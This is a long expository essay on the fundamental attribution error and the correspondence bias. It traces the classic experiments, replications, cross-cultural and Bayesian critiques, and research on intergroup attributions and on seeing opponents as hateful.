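# The fundamental attribution error and seeing opponents as innately evil

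## How psychologists found the bias and explained it, 1958 to 1995

The fundamental attribution error is psychology's best-known name for the mistake of attributing people's behavior to their character when their circumstances would explain it just as well. Suppose a pharmacist gives a customer a curt answer when eleven people are queuing behind her and the other pharmacist has called in sick. Most people in his place would have been short with her, but she goes home thinking he is rude. He may be, but his answer gave her very little evidence of it.

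A disposition is a person's lasting trait, attitude or ability, such as honesty or hostility. The situation is the outside pressures, incentives and constraints under which the person acts. The correspondence bias is the tendency to infer a disposition that matches someone's behaviour even though the situation could explain it, as when an observer hears a man give a curt answer and concludes that he is rude. In 1977 the Stanford psychologist Lee Ross gave the name "fundamental attribution error" to the tendency to overrate dispositions and underrate situations as causes of behaviour. Many writers use the two names interchangeably, though some psychologists treat Ross's error as one explanation of the bias, and others deny that it is an error at all. Outside psychology, people often cite the idea to warn against deciding that one's opponents are simply evil.

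People had noticed the bias before psychologists ran experiments on it. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) begins its history with Kurt Lewin, who complained in 1931 that psychologists explained behaviour the way Aristotle explained falling stones, by a property inside the object. In 1949 Gustav Ichheiser made the same complaint about ordinary people. He called their neglect of circumstances "social blindness" and blamed it for much of what went wrong between the two world wars, when the privileged could not see the predicament of people "living in an invisible jail". He described several ways the blindness could arise and proposed remedies, but almost nobody took notice.

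Fritz Heider worked mainly from everyday experience. In a passage quoted in *Fritz Heider* (Malle and Ickes, 2000), he wrote that he would feel it proper to go on to experiments only after clearing up the basic concepts. His 1958 book treated the layperson as a naive psychologist who tries to understand events by tracing them to lasting dispositions of the person or to stable features of the surroundings. Heider also thought that the layperson's explanations were biased. He wrote that behaviour "tends to engulf the total field", meaning that the observer sees the act and loses sight of its surroundings.

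### The rule a rational observer would follow

Calling a judgment biased requires some idea of what an unbiased one would be. Edward Jones and Keith Davis supplied that in 1965 with a theory of when an act reveals something about the person who performs it. They argued that it does when the person acted freely and the act was unexpected. If everybody favours prohibition, learning that one man voted for it tells an observer nothing new about him. An act also reveals little when the person had many reasons for it that most people would share. If a woman takes a well-paid job in a pleasant city near her parents, her friends learn little about what she values. They learn much more if she takes a badly paid job in a dull town that has one very good orchestra.

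Harold Kelley codified the same logic as the discounting principle, which gives a cause less weight when another plausible cause is present. Gilbert and Malone illustrate it with a balloon, which probably contains helium if it rises on a still day, but whose rise on a windy day is poor evidence of what is inside. The principle also applies to amounts. If a situation provokes a certain amount of anxiety in nearly everyone, an observer should roughly subtract that amount before judging how anxious a person is by nature.

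Discounting serves an observer who has seen only one act. For someone who has watched for longer, Kelley proposed in 1967 what psychologists call the covariation test, in which the observer checks whether other people act the same way, whether this person acts the same way in other situations, and whether the act recurs. The customer in the pharmacy, after one visit, could not check any of these. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* gives the example of Tom, who laughs at every comedian, every time, while nobody else does. The cause must be something about Tom. If instead everyone laughs at one comedian, and Tom laughs whenever she performs but at no other comedian, the cause is the comedian. If Tom laughed at her once and never again, neither explanation fits well, and the observer should ask what was special about that evening.

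### The Castro essays

Jones and Victor Harris, then at Duke University, tested whether people reason in roughly this way. The first of the three experiments in their 1967 paper, *The Attribution of Attitudes*, has become the model for attitude-attribution experiments, in which people judge a writer's true opinion from an essay arguing a side that the writer either chose or was assigned.

Fifty-one psychology students each read an essay of about 200 words on Castro's Cuba, supposedly a student's answer in a political science exam. Jones and Harris had written it to be worth about a C+, with spelling mistakes and crossings-out. Above the essay stood the exam question. In some booklets it told the student to defend Castro's Cuba, in others to criticise it, and in the rest to do either. So each reader knew whether the writer had picked the side. The readers then predicted how the writer would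 honestly respond to ten statements about Cuba. Their answers added up to a score between 10, for an extreme opponent of Castro, and 70, for an extreme supporter. These were the average attitudes that they attributed to the writer:

| | Essay defending Castro | Essay criticising Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 |
| Exam question set the side | 44.10 | 22.87 |

The top row is as expected. In the bottom row, the instructor chose which side each essay took, so a reader who fully discounted the essay would have given the two writers about the same score. The readers discounted it only partly, since the gap between the columns shrank from 42 points to 21. Their own average score was 32.23, so they judged a student who had been told to defend Castro to be about twelve points friendlier to Castro than they were themselves.

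Readers in the cell that averaged 44.10 disagreed widely, though. Their scores had a variance of about 148, against less than 18 in every other cell. Some apparently went by the essay, while others ignored it almost entirely because of the exam question. The experiment therefore shows a group tendency that a fair number of the readers may not have shared.

Jones and Harris had predicted that choice would matter a great deal when the writer took the unpopular side, for Castro, and hardly at all when he took the popular one. The first experiment did not confirm this. The influence of the assigned essays seemed so odd to them that they suspected a flaw. They thought some students might not have paid attention to the exam question, or might not have believed in it.

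Jones and Harris ran the study again with 97 students and a college debate, a setting in which everyone knows that people argue for positions they do not hold. This time the results supported the hypothesis, but the odd result also recurred. Readers rated the attitude toward Castro of the debater whose adviser had told him to defend Castro at 41.33, and that of the debater told to attack Castro at 23.74. They understood that the debater assigned to defend Castro had little choice, rating his freedom at an average of 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Jones and Harris also had some of the readers write an assigned speech themselves beforehand, so that they would know how it felt, but this made no systematic difference. More surprisingly, readers thought that a debater who was told to attack Castro but wrote an evenly balanced speech was no fonder of Castro than one who was told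 to defend him and did so, even though the first debater had in effect disobeyed.

A third experiment replaced the essays with tape-recorded speeches for and against racial segregation, by a speaker with a Northern or a Southern accent. The speaker had a list of ready-made arguments, which should have made listeners less likely to suspect that he had thought of them himself. On a scale from 15 (for segregation) to 105 (against it), listeners still put the Northerner's own view at 59.73 when he had argued for segregation under instruction and at 89.50 when he had argued against it.

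Jones and Harris left open whether they had found an irrational bias in how people see each other or a response to cues that a better design could remove. The writers could in principle have refused, and even an assigned essay lets its author choose and arrange the arguments, so a reader might reasonably see some sincerity in it. Jones and Harris would have expected no effect if the writer had just read out someone else's text. Dozens of replications followed over the next ten years, and according to Gilbert and Malone, some of them ruled out the more obvious flaws, such as misunderstood instructions and unrealistic essays.

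### The quiz game and the name

For a decade this remained a puzzle about essays that interested only specialists. Ross broadened it, starting from an observation about asking questions. In an obituary from Stanford University, he recalls finding that he, too, could ask questions that showed off knowledge he happened to have, and noticing the "tremendous difference between being the questioner and being the answerer".

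In 1977 Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz built an experiment around that difference. Russell (1992) describes the procedure in *The Correspondence Bias*, a thesis devoted to the design. Pairs of university students played a general-knowledge quiz, with the roles of questioner and contestant assigned at random. The questioner made up ten challenging questions, asked the contestant each one, and said after each answer whether it was right. Then both players rated their own and each other's general knowledge compared with that of their peers. In a second experiment, observers also gave ratings.

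Contestants got about four in ten questions right, according to 1Cademy's study notes, *Quizmaster Study Findings*. Both contestants and observers then rated the questioner as more knowledgeable than the contestant, but the questioners did not rate themselves higher.

That last result helps show what went wrong. The ten questions were a badly skewed sample of what the questioner knew, because the questioner had chosen all the topics and nobody saw how much more the questioner didn't know. The questioners could at least remember how they had chosen. Russell later reran the game with 100 students, varying who had made up the questions and how many the contestant got right. When the questions came ready-made and the contestant answered six of them, the effect disappeared. This fits the idea that people were drawing conclusions from the performance they saw, which the role had distorted.

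In the same year Ross published the essay that named the error, "The Intuitive Psychologist and His Shortcomings". According to Stanford's obituary, it argued that much social misunderstanding comes from a general tendency to attribute behaviour to personality rather than external circumstances. Gilbert and Malone find two reasons for calling the error "fundamental". One concerns psychologists, whose famous experiments surprise people only because people underrate the power of situations. Stanley Milgram had shown that ordinary volunteers would give a stranger what they took to be severe electric shocks because a man in a lab coat told them to. If everyone already knew how strong such pressure is, the finding would be obvious.

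The other reason, which Gilbert and Malone think is much more important, concerns the people who took part in the experiments. Ross saw that people had made the same misjudgment in several studies that nobody had connected. Jones and Harris's readers underrated the debate coach's influence, and people who watched a re-creation of Milgram's study underrated the influence of the man in the lab coat. Participants in a well-known study by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith underrated how hard it is to refuse a polite experimenter who asks for a small lie. Ross described them all with one principle, extending an odd finding about reading essays into a general claim about how people understand each other.

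It was still more of a label than an explanation. The usual explanation, which went back to Heider, was that behaviour is more vivid than the situation and people attribute things to whatever catches the eye. Jones and Harris had already remarked that to say behaviour engulfs the field "describes the results without really explaining them". Gilbert and Malone object more sharply that behaviour is the effect the observer wants to explain, and a vivid effect does not favour one cause over another. A patient's conspicuous vomiting gives the doctor no reason to suspect a virus rather than a bacterium. They allow that vivid behaviour can hide the situation from view, but then the error is explained by the observer's failure to see the situation.

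### Four routes to the same mistake

Gilbert and Malone argue that theorists kept disagreeing about the cause because they were studying different things. To judge someone properly, an observer has to notice the situation, form an expectation of how people behave in it, perceive what the person did, and compare that with the expectation. For example, when a hostage denounces his country on television, the observer should see that the captors are threatening him, consider that most people would say anything to stay alive, hear the speech, and ask whether it went further than the threat required. Only if it did should she suspect him of sympathy with his captors. She can go wrong at any of these steps, and the resulting errors look much alike.

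The observer may not know about the situation. A gun outside the camera's view, a parent's threat or a social norm can't be seen in the behaviour. Gilbert and Malone counted the quiz game as an example, since the audience could not see the constraints on the contestants. But knowing the facts of the situation is often not enough, because many pressures work only through the actor's beliefs. A senator who speaks for abortion rights to a women's organisation may be pandering. If she mistakenly believes that she is addressing a convention of priests, the same speech shows real conviction. So the observer needs to know how the actor sees the situation, and people are bad at setting aside what they alone know. Boaz Keysar showed this in 1994 with a story about Linda, who hates a restaurant that Ely recommended and leaves him a note calling it "marvelous, just marvelous". Readers who knew her real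 opinion took the note as sarcasm and expected Ely to do the same, though he had no idea that she had disliked the place.

Even an observer who sees the situation as the actor saw it can misjudge how strongly it acts on people. An easy way to guess what others would do is to imagine what you would do yourself. In 1977 Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked people whether they would wear a signboard reading "Eat at Joe's". Both those who agreed and those who refused thought that most people would choose as they had, and both groups drew conclusions about the character of people who chose differently. People also mispredict their own behavior. When Steven Sherman asked students in 1980 whether they would write an essay against their own views if an experimenter requested it, nearly three quarters said no, but in actual experiments nearly everybody complies. A reader of the Castro essays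 who is sure that she would have refused to write one will therefore naturally wonder about a writer who agreed.

Misjudgments of this kind don't always lead people to overrate the role of character, which complicates Ross's account. Because observers of Milgram's study expect most volunteers to defy the experimenter, they judge the obedient ones too harshly, but they also see nothing remarkable in the few who refused, even though refusing did set them apart. People can also overrate a situation's influence. In a 1958 study by Lloyd Strickland, participants gave a supervisor's monitoring too much credit for an employee's honest work and so underrated the employee's honesty.

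The next error is the most peculiar, because knowledge of the situation causes it. People tend to see what they expect, especially in ambiguous behaviour. In 1976, Melvin Snyder and Arthur Frankel showed students a silent film of an interview with a young woman, telling some that the topic was politics and others that it was sex. Students who learned after the film that the topic was sex correctly allowed for the fact that anyone would be nervous, and concluded that she was probably a less anxious sort of person. Students who learned this before the film came to the opposite conclusion. They expected nervousness, saw a lot of it in her movements, and attributed to her character whatever exceeded the normal amount for an embarrassing conversation. Their reasoning was sound, but they had overestimated how nervous she looked. Telling observers more about someone's circumstances can therefore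 worsen the bias instead of curing it, if the information comes first and the behaviour is ambiguous.

The last route to the bias is haste. In 1988, Daniel Gilbert, Brett Pelham and Douglas Krull proposed that people reverse the sequence above, in which the observer compares before she concludes. In their account, people infer the matching disposition at once and with little effort, and only afterwards correct it for the situation, which takes attention. Anything that uses up attention should then leave the first impression uncorrected.

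To test this, they showed people a silent video of a woman who looked very nervous as she talked to a stranger. Subtitles gave the topics of conversation, which were mundane for some viewers, such as her hobbies, and embarrassing for others, such as her sexual fantasies. Viewers with nothing else to do took the topics into account and judged her a less anxious person when the topics were embarrassing. Viewers who had to rehearse a set of words while they watched judged her an anxious person whatever she was talking about.

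Gilbert, Pelham and Krull made the topics the words to rehearse, because busy viewers might otherwise not have read the subtitles and so not have known about the woman's situation. These viewers repeated the explanation for her nervousness to themselves throughout, yet they were the least likely to use it. Later studies found the same effect with other distractions, such as searching for objects and trying to make a good impression.

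Krull found in 1993 that people who set out to understand the situation reverse the process. They see a nervous woman, infer at once that the topic must be awkward, and then correct for the chance that she is a nervous person. When something distracts them, they correct too little and give the situation too much weight. The direction of the error therefore depends on what the observer wants to find out, and the bias towards character appears when people are asking what somebody is like.

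Gilbert and Malone say bluntly that these experiments show people can make the mistake, but not how often they make it outside the laboratory. Social psychologists choose situations whose power people will underestimate, because those are the ones that interest them, and don't try to pick a representative sample of situations or people.

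## Is the bias real, universal and an error? Tests and critiques since the 1980s

The effect found in the classic experiments has proved unusually robust, but psychologists still dispute whether it is an error. Those experiments used small groups of students, most of them American, which left open whether the results would hold up when other researchers repeated them, and whether they would hold outside the United States. Even an effect found everywhere would not be a mistake if an assigned essay really does tell a reader something about its writer.

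### Repeating the experiments

Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated 28 published experiments with about 15,000 people in 36 countries and territories. Many of the findings did not survive. Only 15 of the 28 effects reappeared in the original direction at the usual level of statistical significance, and the median effect size d fell from 0.60 to 0.15. (An effect size d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations.)

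The correspondence bias was the largest effect they measured on this scale. In their version, 7,197 people read a student's essay for or against the death penalty and then learned that the student had not chosen the side. These readers estimated the student's real attitude on a scale from 1 (against the death penalty) to 15 (in favour). The estimates averaged 10.98 for students who had argued for the death penalty and 4.45 for students who had argued against it, which gives a d of 1.82. The effect was statistically significant in every sample. Readers also expected the students to stick to the same side if they could talk freely, and the gap was wider among readers who found the essay persuasive.

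Every writer in this experiment was assigned a side, so Klein and colleagues could not measure how much readers discounted the assignment. Jones and Harris had measured this by including writers who chose their side. Still, there is now little doubt that people infer a writer's opinion from an essay even when the side was assigned.

The actor–observer asymmetry, the claim that people explain their own acts by situations and other people's by dispositions, has held up much less well. For decades textbooks presented it as a companion to the correspondence bias. In 2006 Bertram Malle pooled 173 published studies of it and found average effects close to zero, between −0.016 and 0.095 depending on how he calculated them. The asymmetry did appear for negative events, so a driver who cuts into a lane may well blame the road markings but call the next driver who does it reckless. For positive events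 it reversed, with people crediting their own successes to character and other people's to luck. This pattern looks more like people flattering themselves than like a general difference between how they see themselves and how they see others.

### Americans, East Asians and everyone else

Klein and colleagues took their death-penalty essays from a 2002 study by Yuri Miyamoto and Shinobu Kitayama, which tested whether Japanese readers would show less of the bias than Americans. The participants were 58 American and 49 Japanese undergraduates. The Americans rated the writer assigned to support capital punishment at 10.82 and the writer assigned to oppose it at 3.30, a d of 2.47. The Japanese rated them at 9.27 and 7.02, a d of 0.74. The Japanese sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval for its d runs from −0.12 to 1.59, which is compatible with no bias or a large one.

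Other comparisons have given mixed results. In 1998 Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett found that Koreans and Americans drew much the same conclusions about a writer's attitude from an essay whose position had been assigned. When the readers first had to write an assigned essay themselves, the Koreans inferred less about the writer's attitude, but the Americans inferred as much as before, like the readers in Jones and Harris's 1967 study who had also written one. The following year Choi, Nisbett and Ara Norenzayan reviewed the research and concluded that East Asians think about character much as Americans do, but pay more attention to the situation as well.

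A 2001 study by Eric Knowles and colleagues suggests how this might work. Distraction stopped American observers from correcting a first impression, as it had in the experiment by Gilbert, Pelham and Krull, but distracted observers in Hong Kong still allowed for the situation. Perhaps people who make this correction often enough learn to do it without effort. If so, one of the main explanations of the bias describes a habit that Americans have, and other people could have a different one.

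*Many Labs 2* provided a much larger test, though not a very direct one. Klein and colleagues scored each country on how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") it was and split the samples at the average score. The correspondence bias had a d of 1.81 in the WEIRD samples and 1.84 in the others, a difference well within chance. The bias did vary between samples by more than chance would produce, but this split did not account for the variation. Klein and colleagues also warned against treating such broad groupings as a test of the original comparison between Americans and Japanese.

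Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, object that the project was poorly designed to find cultural differences. Americans made up 39% of the participants. The rest came largely from universities, and students in different countries may resemble each other more than they resemble their neighbours, whereas over 700 million adults have never been to school. The split also oddly grouped Chile with Germany and Sweden, and Uruguay with the less WEIRD countries. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues simulated projects of this design and found that they had little power to detect cultural variation. However, when they reanalysed the real data with a finer measure of cultural distance, the conclusions hardly changed.

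The complaint about statistical power is weaker for this effect than for most of the other 27, because the effect is so big. In the simulations, a "moderate" influence of culture halved an effect in the countries most distant from the United States. For the correspondence bias, that would be a drop of about 0.9. Even a fraction of that drop should have shown up, since the confidence interval for the less WEIRD samples runs only from 1.74 to 1.94. The complaint about who took part is harder to answer. The bias is common among students in many countries, and the evidence that East Asians show less of it comes from small experiments, but these data tell us little about people with little or no formal schooling.

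A smaller gap between the two writers would not necessarily mean better reasoning, either. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, uses a mathematical model to show that two groups of readers can reason identically and still produce different gaps if they start with different ideas of what most people think. Someone who believes that nearly everybody has moderate views on the death penalty will not change their guess about a writer's view much after reading one essay. Jennings roughly reproduced a contrast between Japanese and American readers this way, although the starting assumptions were speculative.

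### What an assigned essay should tell a reader

Jones and Harris, like Gilbert and Malone after them, assumed that readers should entirely disregard an assigned essay when judging its writer's views. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, argue that this standard is the mistake. It would be right if instructions worked like a power cut, when a dark light bulb gives no reason to think the bulb is broken because any bulb would be dark. But instructions don't work on people so reliably. Some people refuse, and those who disagree with the assigned position are more likely to do so.

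In 1995 Michael Morris and Richard Larrick used Bayes' rule to show that a perfectly rational reader could produce the same kind of gap that psychologists call a bias. The rule revises the probability of a hypothesis according to how much likelier the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Suppose an instructor tells 100 students, half of whom favour a policy, to write in its defence. All 50 supporters comply, as do 70% of the opponents, so supporters write 50 of the 85 essays. A reader of one of these essays should raise her estimate that its writer favours the policy from 50% to about 59%, even though she knows that the instructor chose the side. If the instructor had told everyone to attack the policy, with the same rates of compliance, she should lower her estimate to about 41%.

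The size of the gap that she should show depends on how many people go along with an instruction to argue against their own view:

| Share who comply against their own view | Chance that a writer told to defend the policy supports it | Chance that a writer told to attack the policy supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 51% | 49% |
| 70% | 59% | 41% |
| 30% | 77% | 23% |

So repeating the experiment, even with seven thousand people, shows that there is a gap but not that the readers are irrational. Calling the gap an error also requires knowing how large it should have been.

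To find out what readers were assuming, Morris and Larrick reran the Castro study and also asked participants for the relevant probabilities, such as how likely an opponent of Castro would be to write the essay if told to. The participants' judgments of the writer agreed with their own estimates, so they were reasoning properly given their own assumptions.

Their assumptions may still have been wrong. If nearly everybody complies, as Gilbert and Malone believe, the essay is almost no evidence of its writer's view. Walker and colleagues instead cite Steven Sherman's 1980 study, in which fewer than 70% of students complied when he instructed them to support a controversial school policy. Even 70% compliance makes it hard to justify a gap as large as the one in *Many Labs 2*. To be as generous as possible to the readers, suppose that half of all students support the death penalty, and that every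 supporter belongs at 15 on the scale and every opponent at 1. Compliance of 70% would then justify a gap of about two and a half points between the two writers. The readers' gap was six and a half, which would be justified only if just 36% of people would argue against their own view when told to. That is far lower than the share who actually do, but it isn't far from the quarter or so of Sherman's students who predicted that they would comply.

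This calculation counts only the fact that the writer complied. A real essay carries more information than that, because someone who believes in a cause will probably argue for it better. Jennings's model takes this into account. It assumes that a writer under pressure aims for a point somewhere between her own attitude, a, and the position she has to take, p, depending on the strength of the pressure, s, which runs from 0 to 1:

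expected essay = a × (1 − s) + p × s

If a writer whose own attitude is −2 must argue for +2 under pressure of 0.5, she will tend to produce a neutral essay, at 0, while a writer whose attitude is already +2 will produce one at +2. A strong essay is therefore more likely to have come from the second writer. Jennings also ran the experiment with 127 students, asking them how extreme the essay was and how it compared with what the professor had requested. The gap between the two writers was 1.71 points both in the students' judgments and in the model. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jennings tried several values for the strength of the pressure and kept the one that fitted best, 0.75.

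Walker and colleagues extend the argument from essays to behaviour in general. Their example is a museum visitor who puts money in a donation jar while an attendant watches. They add the influence of the situation, s, to that of the visitor's disposition, d, and the sum determines the probability a that she donates:

log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

Without the attendant, s is zero, and a generous visitor with a d of 1 donates 73% of the time, while a stingy one with a d of −1 donates 27% of the time. Seeing a donation therefore favours the generous visitor by nearly three to one. If the attendant's presence raises s to 1.5, these figures rise to 92% and 62%. A donation then favours the generous visitor by only about one and a half to one, so an observer should give it less weight but not ignore it.

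The equation also explains a result that Ross's account has trouble explaining. In 1982 George Quattrone found that people who already know somebody's disposition, and have to judge the situation, overestimate the situation's influence. Someone who believed that character is strong and circumstances are weak would not do this, so Ross's defenders need a second bias to account for it. The equation does not need one, because s and d play the same part in it, and an observer who knows either one should only partly discount the other.

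Jennings points out that a judgment can follow correctly from what a person believes and still be false. In 1989 Glenn Reeder and colleagues had participants judge the beliefs of other participants who had actually written essays under instruction. The judgments were closer to the positions in the essays than to the beliefs the writers reported. Under the Bayesian argument, readers reason correctly, but they may still be wrong about how hard it is to refuse such instructions.

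### A test with money

Economists have since looked for the bias where the rational answer is much easier to calculate. Han, Liu and Loewenstein (2022), in *Confusing Context with Character*, ran an online experiment with 817 people. Each participant first decided how much of $2.00 to give to someone else. A random draw then put some of them in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by acting selfishly whatever the other does, and the rest in a game in which each player earns more by cooperating. In the main version, participants played one game, saw how someone had behaved in the other, and could see the payoffs of both. Finally, they chose between the first-stage gifts of two players, one from each game, and stated how much they would pay to receive the one they chose.

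The draw put equally generous people in both games. Some participants would have good reason to prefer one player or the other because of what they had seen, but on average they should have paid nothing extra for a player from the cooperative game. They were willing to pay 11.67 cents, or about 6% of the money that the giver had to divide. They could not have been returning a favour, because their choice did nothing for the player they chose. Everyone had also decided on the gifts before playing, so participants could not have thought that the pleasant game had made its players kinder.

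Han and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. When participants played both games themselves, with different partners, they still paid extra, though less. When they also learned what each partner had done in the other game, the premium fell to two cents, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In another version, participants chose between a gift from someone they had played with and one from a stranger. They paid to receive a cooperative-game player's gift instead of the stranger's, and to receive the stranger's instead of a prisoner's dilemma player's. So they gave people too much credit for cooperating when it benefited them, and too little when it left them worse off.

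This is the best evidence that the bias can be a real error, but it does not refute Morris and Larrick. The premium should average out to zero only if participants have roughly the right idea of how people behave in each game. If they expect fewer people to cooperate in the cooperative game than actually do, they will think too highly of every cooperator, however carefully they reason. But then they are underestimating how strongly incentives affect behaviour, which is the error Ross described. That would also explain why they stopped making the error when they had information about both games.

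### Whether "person or situation" is the right question

Bertram Gawronski drew a different lesson in a 2004 paper subtitled "The fundamental attribution error is dead, long live the correspondence bias." He accepts that the correspondence bias exists but rejects Ross's explanation of it, because he finds that people already know that situations matter. In his view, they have reasonable theories about how situations work but misapply them. On this account, telling people that circumstances are powerful would not help them much, because they already believe it.

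Other critics reject the distinction between person and situation that both names depend on. John Sabini and colleagues argued in 2001 that a psychologist can redescribe most situational pressure as a disposition. If a student writes a pro-Castro essay because an instructor told him to, one can say that the situation made him do it, or that his disposition to please instructors outweighed his wish to speak his mind. On the second description, readers who infer something about his character are not wrong to do so, although they may infer the wrong trait.

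Malle objected in 1999 that sorting explanations into "person" and "situation" does not fit how people explain deliberate acts. They mostly give reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires on which the person acted. Suppose a senator votes for a bill "because an election is coming". A psychologist using the two categories would classify this explanation as situational and "because she wants to be re-elected" as personal, though both describe the same motive. A belief such as "she thought the bill would cut crime" is neither a lasting trait nor an outside pressure. If Malle is right, many studies that counted how often people mention the person or the situation were partly measuring how people worded their explanations.

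The essay experiments don't depend on that kind of counting, because their readers had to say what a writer thought about the death penalty, and the writer either held the view they named or didn't.

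## From misjudged individuals to evil enemies, 1979 to 2018

The people who read the Castro and death-penalty essays had no quarrel with the writers. In 1979 the American social psychologist Thomas Pettigrew considered how people judge groups they dislike. He proposed that prejudiced people blame an outgroup's bad acts on its nature, sometimes even on its genes, and explain its good acts away. (An outgroup is a group the observer does not belong to, and the observer's own group is the ingroup.) He called this the ultimate attribution error and expected it to be strongest between groups with a history of intense conflict.

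Pettigrew listed four ways of explaining away good acts. Suppose a man who thinks immigrants are incompetent meets one who has built up a thriving bakery. He can keep his belief by deciding that the baker is an exception, that the baker had luck or a special advantage such as a government grant, that the baker succeeded only by working extraordinarily hard, or that customers went out of their way to help.

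### Testing Pettigrew's proposal

In 1990 Miles Hewstone reviewed 19 published studies and found only limited support for the proposal. People tended to attribute good acts to character more often when their own group did them than when an outgroup did, and bad acts less often. They also tended to blame an outgroup's failures on lack of ability and credit its successes to luck, effort or an easy task. But these biases were far from universal. *Attributional Bias and Identity in a Conflict Region* (Hunter and Stringer, 1999) summarises the review as showing that a study would typically find them on some measures and not on others.

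Hunter and Stringer's own results were just as patchy. They gave 114 boys aged 14 and 15, from religiously segregated schools in Northern Ireland, sixteen short stories in which someone with a recognisably Protestant or Catholic name treated them well or badly. In one, he returned a parent's lost wage packet or ran off with it. The boys picked the likeliest of four explanations, two of which concerned the man himself and two his circumstances. They chose an explanation about the man himself this often:

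| | Good act, own group | Good act, other group | Bad act, own group | Bad act, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic boys | 60% | 52% | 42% | 48% |
| Protestant boys | 64% | 62% | 50% | 50% |

The Catholic boys showed both halves of Pettigrew's pattern, though the differences were small, and the Protestant boys showed neither. Hunter and Stringer suggest that Protestants who credited a Catholic's kindness to his character may have been treating him as a special case, "not like other Catholics". They admit they thought of this explanation after seeing the results. The explanation also makes the theory very hard to refute, because both crediting an outgroup with good character and refusing to do so would then count as prejudice.

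A later study of 148 Indians and 145 Pakistanis, with Hindus and Muslims in both countries, also used hypothetical stories. The prediction about bad acts received little support, because participants were not consistently more likely to blame character when the wrongdoer belonged to the other religion. The prediction about good acts had more support, though not on every measure. Overall, people favoured their own group more than they disparaged the other. In *Intergroup Attributions and Affective Consequences in Majority and Minority Groups*, Islam and Hewstone found that Muslims and Hindus in Bangladesh both favoured their own group, but only the Muslims, who were the majority, disparaged the other.

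The results fit Pettigrew's theory better when the violence was real. In *Intergroup attribution bias in the context of extreme intergroup conflict*, Amarina, Hornsey and Gallois had 282 Indonesians read a newspaper article about a violent incident in Ambon, where Christians and Muslims had been killing each other. Both groups blamed the other side's violence on character more than they did their own side's. This fits Pettigrew's expectation about intense conflict, but it is one study, and the Northern Irish boys also lived with a violent conflict. People often give their own side the benefit of the doubt, but there is much weaker evidence that they generally blame an outgroup's bad acts on its nature.

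### Love for us, hatred for them

These studies examined whether people blame character or circumstances, but someone who sees an opponent as evil usually has a particular motive in mind. *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) measured how much people attribute each side's actions in a conflict to love for its own members and how much to hatred of the other side.

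They began with 285 American Democrats and Republicans, who rated either their own party or the opposing one on a seven-point scale. People rated their own party's love at 4.47 and its hate at 3.63. They rated the opposing party's love at 3.53 and its hate at 4.56. Interviewers then asked representative samples of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. These were the averages on a scale from 1 to 4:

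| | Love of their own side | Hatred of the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Israelis judging Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis judging Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians judging Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians judging Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Israelis and Palestinians each saw more love than hate in their own side and more hate than love in the other. The Israelis rated Palestinian hatred at 3.27, almost exactly what the Palestinians reported, but they rated Palestinian love more than a point lower than the Palestinians did. The Palestinians rated Israeli hatred more than a point higher than the Israelis did. People may flatter themselves when they describe their own motives, so a gap between the two accounts doesn't show which one is wrong. Waytz and colleagues therefore use "bias" to mean a tendency, which may or may not be an error.

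In another sample of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence to hate more than love were more likely to agree that Palestinians cannot change their basic characteristics (correlation 0.27) and less willing to negotiate (−0.23). Agreement with that statement is about as close as this research comes to measuring a belief that an enemy is innately bad. Both correlations were modest, and neither shows which attitude came first.

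Finally, Waytz and colleagues tested whether money could change people's judgments. They asked 331 Democrats and Republicans about both parties and told some of them that they could earn $12 by judging the other party's motives accurately. People who weren't offered money rated the other party's hate at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those who were offered money rated love higher than hate, at 4.70 and 4.35.

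Participants offered the $12 knew that the researchers would compare their answers with those of the other party, so they may have been guessing what their opponents would say about themselves. But the offer also seemed to affect other views. Participants who received it were slightly more optimistic about reaching agreement and slightly less inclined to think their opponents couldn't change, with a d of 0.24 for each. They were not significantly more willing to negotiate. Only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans.

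Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, replicated the basic asymmetry in samples of 635 and 641 Americans, and found it again when they questioned most of the second sample three months later. People who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more negatively, but they did not judge their own party's motives more positively.

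People are sometimes right to think that hatred motivates their opponents. In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm used experimental games between supporters of rival sports clubs and political parties. They found that hatred of the other side can be a real motive, depending on how hostile the groups are and whether they are in a moral conflict.

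### Yudkowsky's argument about enemies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, drew advice about enemies from the correspondence bias in two blog posts in June 2007, seven years before Waytz and colleagues published.

The first, *Correspondence Bias*, starts from Gilbert and Malone's definition and adds an argument about probability. Someone sees a stranger kick a vending machine and concludes that he is an angry person. The stranger knows that his bus was late, his report is overdue and the machine has taken his lunch money for the second day in a row. Yudkowsky points out that late buses are much more common than people with exceptionally bad tempers. Most people are close to average in any given respect, so an observer should consider ordinary causes before concluding that someone has an extraordinary character.

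Suppose, as an invented example, that one person in fifty has a violent temper and kicks one in ten of the vending machines he uses, while everybody else kicks one in a hundred. If 5,000 people each use a machine, the 100 with violent tempers will account for 10 kicks and the other 4,900 for 49. Only about one kicker in six has a violent temper, so Yudkowsky is right that "angry person" is usually the wrong conclusion. But a kick still raises the chance that someone has a violent temper from 2% to 17%, so an observer who ignored it would also be making a mistake, as Morris and Larrick's Bayesian argument implies.

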